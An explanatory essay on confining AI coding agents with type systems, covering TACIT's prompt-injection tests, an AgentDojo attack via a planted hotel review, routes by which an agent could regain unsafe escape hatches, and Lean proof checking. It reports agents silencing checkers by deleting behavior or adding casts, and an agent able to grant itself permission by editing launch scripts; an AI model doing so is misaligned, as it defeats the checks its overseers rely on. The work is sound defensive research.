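Across both models, there were 13 leaks in 262 trials without typed protection and none in 262 with it, so the comparison rests on only 13 leaks. Sonnet resisted all 120 injections without the types, so those trials don't show whether the types work. The main reason to trust the protection is that, if the compiler is correct, a program that leaks a secret directly won't compile. The 13 cases show that the protection holds up against ordinary attempts. The test only looked for secret text in the output, so it would have missed a leak through timing.

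The protection did not make agents worse at their ordinary tasks. Sonnet gave correct answers in 99.2% of the 120 trials with wrapped secrets and 83.3% with plain text. MiniMax's rates were 90.0% and 88.3%. The researchers suspect that Sonnet's gap comes from their setup, since Sonnet often ran out of time or turns. Sonnet also sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection instead of finishing the task.

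### The one AgentDojo attack that got through

Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, an existing set of prompt-injection tests with a simulated bank, office, Slack workspace and travel service. They tested two other models against 963 attacks each, and only one attack succeeded.

In that trial, the user asked the agent to book hotel A, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for hotel B among hotel A's reviews. The agent, running on o4-mini-high, booked hotel A. But it also quoted the reviews to the user word for word, including the planted recommendation. AgentDojo scores this attack by searching the answer for particular text, so it counted the attack as a success.

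The researchers argue that this is a limitation of the scoring, not a hole in the type system, because the policy allows public reviews to reach the user. They are right about the types, which control where information may go, not whether it is honest. But the attacker still got an advertisement in front of the user under the agent's name.

They also compared TACIT's results with those published for CaMeL, a system that tracks sensitive data while the agent's program runs. They describe the two systems' success rates on ordinary tasks as comparable, but some of the rates differ widely. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1.4%.

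### What typed code costs an agent

Writing Scala instead of calling tools directly made little difference to agents' performance. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% through TACIT and 43.3% with its usual tools, a difference of five problems. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with typed code.

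In the τ²-bench tests, between 0.32% and 7.93% of the agents' programs had to be retried, usually only once or twice. Many of the errors were unrelated to capabilities. For example, some programs misused the dollar sign, which has a special meaning in some Scala strings. Compiling a typical program took less than a second.

Someone also has to write the library. The reusable part of TACIT is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and describing the tools for the airline and the shop took a few hundred more lines each. Only writing the reusable part requires expertise in capture checking.

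### No search for compiler bugs

None of these experiments looked for flaws in the compiler. The injections and pretexts were designed to fool a model, and the models were not asked to find a program that the capture checker wrongly accepts. TACIT's threat model includes an attacker who would look for such a program, but it also assumes that the compiler is correct.

One programmer found such a flaw in 2025 without trying to attack anything. The forum thread *Capture leak when using varargs?* concerns a function named `oneOf`, which takes one or more actions and picks one at random. The compiler accepted a result type that listed only the first action's capabilities. A reply confirmed the bug and added that the compiler would even have accepted a pure type. An agent could have used this bug to give a pure type to a function that writes to a file and pass it to `map`, without a cast or any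 other banned feature. A release candidate of Scala 3.8 still had the bug after the developers had merged a fix, but a test build from late December 2025 rejected the code.

The developers have kept fixing the checks since then. *github scala/scala3 3.8.4-RC1* lists "Fixes to Safe Mode Checking", and *github scala/scala3 3.9.0-RC1* lists "Don't assume classes with self aliases to be pure". These titles don't show whether an agent could have exploited the errors.

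Machine-checked proofs cover the core language behind capture checking, but Odersky and colleagues note that safe mode's own guarantees have yet to be proved. Safe mode remains experimental in Scala 3.9, a long-term support release. Mazur's *Scala 3.9 LTS released!* names one language feature that became stable in that version, a mechanism for implicit conversions.

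## Whether an AI agent must be denied every escape hatch

Safe mode denies agents every escape hatch that Scala's developers know of, and TACIT's agents did their ordinary work about as well with it as without it. A complete ban is therefore practical, at least for short programs that call a prepared library, but this doesn't show that a ban is necessary. Scala's developers recommend keeping hatches out of agent-generated and other untrusted code "that does not pass review", which doesn't rule them out in code that does.

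The case for a complete ban has three premises:

1. One general hatch in an agent's code voids every limit that types place on code in the same process.
2. An agent that can use a hatch sometimes will, by mistake, because of a hostile prompt, or to get past a compile error.
3. Review will not reliably catch the misuse before the code runs.

If all three are true, a host that relies on types to confine an agent must deny it every general hatch. The argument doesn't apply to a host that confines the agent some other way and uses types only to reduce mistakes.

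### What a single hatch can undo

A single use of `unsafePerformIO`, Rust's `transmute` or a call to C is enough to void the effect and capability guarantees. Each lets a program perform any effect or treat any value as any type, so an agent that has one can use everything its process can reach.

Some hatches are more powerful than they look. Suppose a host lets Haskell code hide a single effect behind a pure type, the creation of a mutable cell. Creating a cell touches no files and nobody else's memory, but the Haskell `cast` function needed only a cell with a polymorphic type. By contrast, no program can build a cast from a hatch that only appends text to a log. A host therefore has to judge a hatch by what a hostile author could build from it.

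The damage is also confined to the process. If the operating system denies a process network access, an unchecked cast doesn't restore it.

### How often coding agents add hatches

Most of the evidence comes from TypeScript and Python, whose types do not record effects. Any code in these languages can open files, so an escape hatch voids only type checking. The studies measure how readily agents use hatches in ordinary work and provide little evidence about how much harm follows.

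TypeScript adds types to JavaScript, and its type `any` switches off checking for a value:

```typescript
function total(order: any): number {
  return order.price * order.quantity;
}
```

The compiler accepts `total("hello")`, which returns "not a number" when the program runs. Lee, Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, compared uses of `any` and other type constructs in 545 type-related pull requests (proposed changes that maintainers can review before accepting) by five coding agents and 269 by people. The agents added `any` 2.16 times per pull request on average, and the people 0.24 times. The agents also made more use of type assertions, which are TypeScript's unchecked casts, and of a mark that tells the compiler to assume a value is not null.

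The ninefold difference is between averages, which a few pull requests can dominate. Lee and colleagues report an effect size of 0.32, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, so the standard deviation must be about six. With an average of only 2.16, a few pull requests must have contained a great many `any`s and most contained few or none. The comparison is also per pull request rather than per line, and the agents' changes used at least twice as many kinds of advanced type feature, so they may have been larger or of a different sort. Results also varied by agent, with Cursor adding 2.46 `any`s for each one it removed and GitHub's Copilot removing more than it added.

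The software around a model also affects the rate. *Prompt Less, Infer More* (2026) reports that Aider produced 82.3% more uses of `Any`, Python's equivalent, than another tool when both used the same three models to add types to Python projects.

For Rust, the largest example is Bun's port from Zig, which Claude wrote in 11 days. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, counts about 13,000 uses of `unsafe`, covering some 27,000 of 780,000 lines. Of these uses, 78% are a single line, such as a call to a C library. No team of people did the same port, so these figures can't be compared with human work. Sumner also asked for a faithful translation of the Zig code, which makes a lot of unsafe code likely whoever writes it.

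The reason agents use hatches is harder to establish. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents put successful compilation ahead of lasting type safety, but they counted keywords in finished changes, which is not evidence of motive. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) comes closer to direct evidence, with experiments in which agents had to repair violations of a project's own rules. In some Python repairs, agents satisfied a rule about which parts of a program may depend on which others by deleting the behavior in question when they should have moved it. The checker then reported no violation, but the program no longer did its job. An agent that adds a cast to silence a type error is doing something similar.

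An agent can also be right to use an escape hatch. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that decides whether a warning from a code checker is correct, then fixes the code or suppresses the warning. Its developers tell it to prefer a comment that suppresses warnings on one line over an annotation that can cover an entire class, because the latter may also hide warnings about code added later.

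Broader measures of code quality are mixed. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, commits written almost entirely by agents introduced vulnerabilities flagged by a scanner at about 3.8 times the rate of commits written only by people. But *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than people's. Developers revert changes when they notice a problem, and an unneeded cast in working code may never cause one they notice.

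Agents may also face hostile prompts. The TACIT experiments showed that a model without typed protection can leak secrets when its user asks for them, and Odersky and colleagues cite two attacks on real products. In one, a researcher used Anthropic's file service to extract a user's data. In the other, a malicious repository's configuration made a coding tool run commands silently. Odersky and colleagues also expect companies to run hundreds or thousands of agents with little supervision, which makes even rare mistakes matter. If an agent has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing a hatch in each program, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 programs.

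None of these studies counts escape hatches in a language with effect or capability types. But the premise is only that agents sometimes use a hatch when they shouldn't, and the evidence for that is strong. The case for a ban doesn't depend on agents doing so more often than people, a claim supported mainly by one study of TypeScript.

### What reviewers catch

People often leave no recorded review of agents' code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined repositories that received pull requests from both agents and people. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had some review activity, but in 57.63% of those, all of it came from other agents. People left a recorded review on about 30% of the agents' pull requests, though maintainers may read a change without commenting.

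*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that maintainers merged pull requests co-written with AI significantly faster and with minimal feedback, although more than two thirds came from contributors who had not previously owned any of the project's code. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) identified 675 security-related changes among more than 33,000 by agents. Many were merged despite containing flaws, including ones that let an attacker's file name lead outside the intended folder. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 22.7% of the agent-introduced problems detected by automatic checkers were still in the latest version of the code.

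Lee and colleagues found that maintainers accepted 45.8% of the agents' type-related pull requests and only 25.3% of people's, and suggest that projects may be accumulating problems by accepting the agents' work. The study's rejection rates weaken this evidence, because maintainers rejected 42.6% of the agents' pull requests but only 2.6% of people's, leaving 72% of people's without a decision. Among pull requests with a decision, maintainers accepted about 52% from agents and 91% from people.

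A program can detect the word `unsafe` or a Scala cast every time, so a host doesn't need a person for that. Judging whether a permitted use is sound is harder. In Bun's port, two other instances of Claude reviewed each change, instructed to assume it was wrong. They caught some subtle errors, including one where the Rust code gave a C library the address of an object and then freed the object, while the library still held the address and would later free it again. The code compiled and looked plausible. Yet an AI-generated audit by Bun, a week after the port was merged, still found functions marked safe that could cause undefined behavior. Correcting them is the first step in its repair plan.

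The third premise is therefore true only when a hatch is used unsoundly, not whenever one is present. This favors a ban, because a compiler can enforce one without anyone having to judge whether each use is sound.

### What a complete ban has to cover

An agent that works on a whole project can edit much more than the file the compiler checks. The host has to close each of these routes:

| What the agent may control | How it could get a hatch back | What the host has to do |
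|---|---|---|
| Source text | Write a cast or an `unsafe` block | Set the safe subset on the compiler's command line |
| Dependencies | Add a library that contains hatches | Choose the permitted libraries and versions |
| Safety labels | Mark its own module Trustworthy or `@assumeSafe` | Give such labels no force in code the agent wrote |
| Build settings | Remove `-XSafe` from a build file, or add `--add-opens` to a launch script | Keep these files where the agent can't write |
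| Code that runs during compilation | Add a Rust build script or use Template Haskell | Refuse it, or compile in a sandbox |

Dependencies are a danger even if the agent is honest. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and an attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) studies this problem using 2,794 Rust coding tasks and notes that the names often look plausible enough for users to install the package without checking. Banning `unsafe` in the agent's own code does not restrict the code in such a package.

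An agent that can edit build settings may be able to lift a ban on escape hatches. Pressler and colleagues gave only the application's developer the power to permit unsafe features in Java, assuming that libraries and applications have different authors. But a coding agent may write the library code and also edit the launch script, which lets it grant itself permission. Java can't prevent this, so even a ban built into the language depends on file permissions that the language doesn't control.

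Telling an agent not to use escape hatches is not a substitute for blocking them. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) examined 4,550 pull requests for instructions about logging, the messages a program records as it runs. Only 4.7% of them, about 200, had such instructions, and agents failed to follow them 67% of the time. The sample is small and logging matters less than safety to most users, but the paper's proposed remedy, an automatic check that rejects the code, also applies to escape hatches.

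The ban must also apply outside the compiler, to stored objects that the agent could alter and to commands such as `sbt` that compile the agent's code without the restrictions.

### Permitting some hatches

If an agent is denied every escape hatch, someone else has to write any code that needs one. That code is a small library for an agent that answers customers or sorts files, but a complete ban is unworkable for an agent that ports a JavaScript runtime to Rust, because part of the work is calling C. Four alternatives allow some escape hatches.

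With reviewed wrappers, the agent may propose code that uses a hatch, but the host accepts it only inside a wrapper that a person has approved. This slightly extends what Safe Haskell and Scala already allow. At five minutes per block, reviewing Bun's 13,365 unsafe blocks would take one person about 28 working weeks. Rust developers may get some help from the standard safety tags described earlier, which Rao and colleagues have formally proposed for official support.

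Experts also make mistakes in wrappers. In *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, Bae (2026) reports that Microsoft researchers used an AI scanner to find several memory errors in Rust's own library, including some that entirely safe code could trigger. Bae attributes them to wrongly assuming that other code will not stop with an error partway through, that user-supplied code is correct, or that the underlying system behaves as expected. The assumption about user-supplied code also undermines Scala's example of a memo cache. But a wrapper's maintainers can correct it once for everyone, whereas an agent that uses escape hatches freely can make a new mistake in each program.

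**A narrow hatch for one effect.** Agents, like people, often want to print values while they look for a bug, and TACIT's types forbid printing inside `map`. A host could permit that one effect:

```scala
@assumeSafe
object Trace:
  def note(text: String): Unit =
    UserLog.append(text)
```

The type of `note` mentions no capability, so under Scala's documented rules a pure function could call it, even on a secret. This is safe only if the agent can never read the log. If the host's software copies recent log entries into the agent's next prompt, as many coding tools do with a program's output, the secret leaks. The designer has to find out everywhere the text goes and limit its length so it can't fill the disk. A mistake exposes only what passes through the log, and the agent gains no way to delete files or forge permits.

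An agent could be allowed to wrap unsafe code if it also writes a formal proof that the wrapper is safe and a checker verifies the proof. Scala's developers mention machine-assisted proof as one way to justify `@assumeSafe`. The reviewer then reads only the statement the agent proved, which may be far shorter than the code. But the statement has to be right. An agent could prove both conditions that Scala's developers set for the memo cache, and the cache would still leak secrets to a caller who declares all keys equal. To rule out such leaks, the agent would have to prove that no safe program can detect whether the cache is there, which is much harder.

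One option is to allow escape hatches but have the operating system confine the agent to a sandbox, so that the types only help it avoid errors. The agent can then use C libraries and existing packages freely, but it can also access anything inside the sandbox, including secrets that the types were supposed to keep wrapped. For critical systems, Odersky and colleagues would ban escape hatches even inside the sandbox.

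| Approach | What confines the agent | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hatches in the agent's code | Types | A library for everything the agent needs | A compiler bug or an unsound wrapper |
| Hatches in reviewed wrappers | Types | Reviewers' time | Reviewers miss an error |
| One narrow hatch | Types, except for one effect | Tracing who can observe the effect | The effect reaches someone the designer forgot |
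| Unsafe code with a proof | Types and the proof | A formal specification | The specification leaves something out |
| Sandbox, hatches allowed | The operating system | Coarse permissions | The agent misuses what is in the sandbox |
| Sandbox, no hatches | Both | The costs of both | A command or bug bypasses the types, and the sandbox permits the harm |

Scala's `@assumeSafe` can support the wrappers, the narrow hatch and the proof, since the compiler doesn't check how the author verified the module. A host can therefore start with a complete ban and add wrappers as the agent needs them.

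### Virtual machines and limits on data

Smith came to prefer virtual machines for running students' programs, and in a 2021 message to the Haskell-Cafe mailing list called it a "big mistake" to use Safe Haskell for that job today. If that is right in general, it makes no difference whether an agent uses `unsafePerformIO`, because the agent runs inside a virtual machine that the host discards afterwards.

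The argument is convincing in Smith's case. A student's program needs no secrets and no network, so the host can leave both out. The same is true of an agent that fixes a bug in a public project and returns a patch, as long as someone checks the patch before running it anywhere else.

The difficulty comes when the agent needs two abilities that are dangerous only in combination. In TACIT's example, an agent reads confidential contracts and exchanges messages with a cloud model. A virtual machine that allows both also allows the agent to send a contract to the cloud, because the machine's network rules control where data goes regardless of which file it came from.

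The host could use two machines. One would have no network connection and would hold the contracts and a local model, and the other would run the cloud agent. The agent would send programs to the isolated machine and receive nothing back, and the user would read the summaries on the isolated machine. This protects the contracts without any type checking. But the host has to decide in advance which work goes where, and any program that mixes public and secret data has to be split in two. A firm whose clients must not see each other's contracts needs a machine for each client. With typed wrappers, a single program can fetch a public template from the web, fill it in with secret figures and save the result, and the compiler checks that the figures go nowhere else.

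CaMeL instead gets such fine control by labeling data while the program runs. Odersky and colleagues object that the labels disappear once a value enters the model's conversation as ordinary text.

So virtual machines make a ban on escape hatches unnecessary where access is all or nothing. Only types or run-time labels can express limits on how particular data flows inside one program, and the types can't enforce those limits if the agent can use a cast.

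### Lean's hatches

Lean is a useful test of whether people can accept machine-written code that they haven't read. It has escape hatches, and agents write enormous amounts of code in it, yet mathematicians rely on the results. They detect uses of the hatches after the code is written rather than banning them from the language.

A programmer can give Lean a false theorem in three documented ways:

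```lean
theorem first : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry

axiom trustMe : 2 + 2 = 5
theorem second : 2 + 2 = 5 := trustMe

def fake : Bool := true
@[implemented_by fake] def answer : Bool := false
theorem third : answer = true := by native_decide
```

`sorry` stands in for a missing proof, so people can work on a large proof out of order. `axiom` adds an assumption that Lean accepts without proof. `native_decide` compiles a test, runs it, and accepts the result, which is much faster than having the kernel check every step. But a programmer can attach a different compiled version to a definition. Here `answer` is defined as false, but the compiled program uses `fake` instead and returns true.

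This last escape hatch has legitimate uses. In a 2025 discussion on Lean Zulip, the Lean community's forum, Henrik Böving explains that it suits people who write their own test and want to run it at full speed, when no third party can insert code. Kim Morrison adds in the same thread that Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, does not allow it.

Lean turns all three hatches into axioms, and the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. According to Lean's language reference, the list for an ordinary proof should contain only `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, which are standard axioms of Lean's logic. If `sorryAx` appears, the proof of the theorem or of something it depends on is unfinished. Compiled evaluation appears as an axiom with `_native` in its name, or as `Lean.trustCompiler` in earlier versions of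 Lean. The list is needed because the editor can show a check mark on a theorem even if a theorem it depends on uses `sorry`.

### Rechecking a machine-written proof

A hostile author can defeat `#print axioms` too. Lean programs can extend Lean, and some extensions can add a theorem without the kernel checking it. A thread on Lean Zulip (2023) shows a proof of `False`, from which any statement can be proved, for which the command reports no axioms. Participants thought this was a minor problem because Lean users didn't usually face adversaries, and they recommended an external checker for cases where they did.

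In May 2025, Rute (2025) wrote that such a checker should recheck exported proofs in a trusted kernel and independently determine which axioms each one uses. Rute warned against relying on `#print axioms` for this, because that command is part of the user interface and may have bugs. A participant on Lean Zulip said the same month that the existing tool, lean4checker, did not accept `native_decide`.

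Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers now recommend for dishonest proofs, works roughly like this:

1. A trusted person writes a challenge file that states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof.
2. The agent writes a solution file that contains a theorem of the same name.
3. Comparator compiles the solution inside Landrun, a Linux sandbox, because compiling Lean code can run arbitrary programs.
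4. It exports the result, confirms that the statements match, and rejects the proof if it depends on any axiom outside a permitted list.
5. The kernel checks the exported proof, and the user can have nanoda, an independent checker, do so as well.

The trusted person has to write the challenge carefully. In an example from Lean's documentation for the tool, the challenge leaves a number called `large` undefined and asks for a proof that it exceeds 37, so a solution that defines it as 38 passes. That is harmless in an exercise, but if a challenge left open a definition central to a famous conjecture, an agent could choose one that made the theorem trivial. Rute argued in December 2025 for challenge files that import nothing outside Mathlib, so that everyone has a clear target. The tool's introduction, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator*, also cautioned that nobody had yet independently tested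 the tool's resistance to malicious input. The kernel bugs of summer 2026 showed that the caution was justified.

Independent computer checks also led the Lean community to accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it on 21 November, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein (2026), an outside mathematician, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that computer checks also confirmed a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November. When checkers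 can verify every step of a proof, people need to read closely only the statement of the theorem and the definitions behind it.

### Where the comparison with Lean ends

A similar procedure for an agent's Scala or Haskell program would list every hatch the program depends on and reject the program if any were unapproved. Safe Haskell's trust check does part of this by working out which packages a program's safety depends on. But the list could never be as short as Lean's. Nearly everything in Mathlib rests on three axioms that mathematicians understand well, while a Rust program rests on thousands of unsafe library functions, most of which nobody has proved correct.

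A proof also doesn't have to run, so once Comparator has exported it, the host can delete everything else the agent wrote, leaving no hostile code that could do harm. An agent's program is useful only if it runs with access to real files and network connections, so the host has to trust the compiler's translation and the libraries as well as the type checker.

The two also differ in what a successful check establishes. A mathematician with a valid proof of the right statement has what they wanted, but a program can pass the capture checker and still delete the wrong file in a folder it was allowed to change. To rule that out, someone would have to specify what the program should do in every case, and most requests to agents are too vague for that.

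Wrongly accepting a program also does more harm than wrongly accepting a proof, because a secret that the program has sent can't be taken back. Mathematicians can withdraw a theorem if a better checker later rejects its proof, as happened with the false Collatz result.

One practice that does carry over is using a second checker. Scala's capture checking is part of a single compiler, so if that compiler wrongly accepts a program, no other tool will catch the error. An independent checker written from the same rules would catch some of those errors, but not an error in the rules themselves, such as the one that let Java programs use `null` as false evidence.
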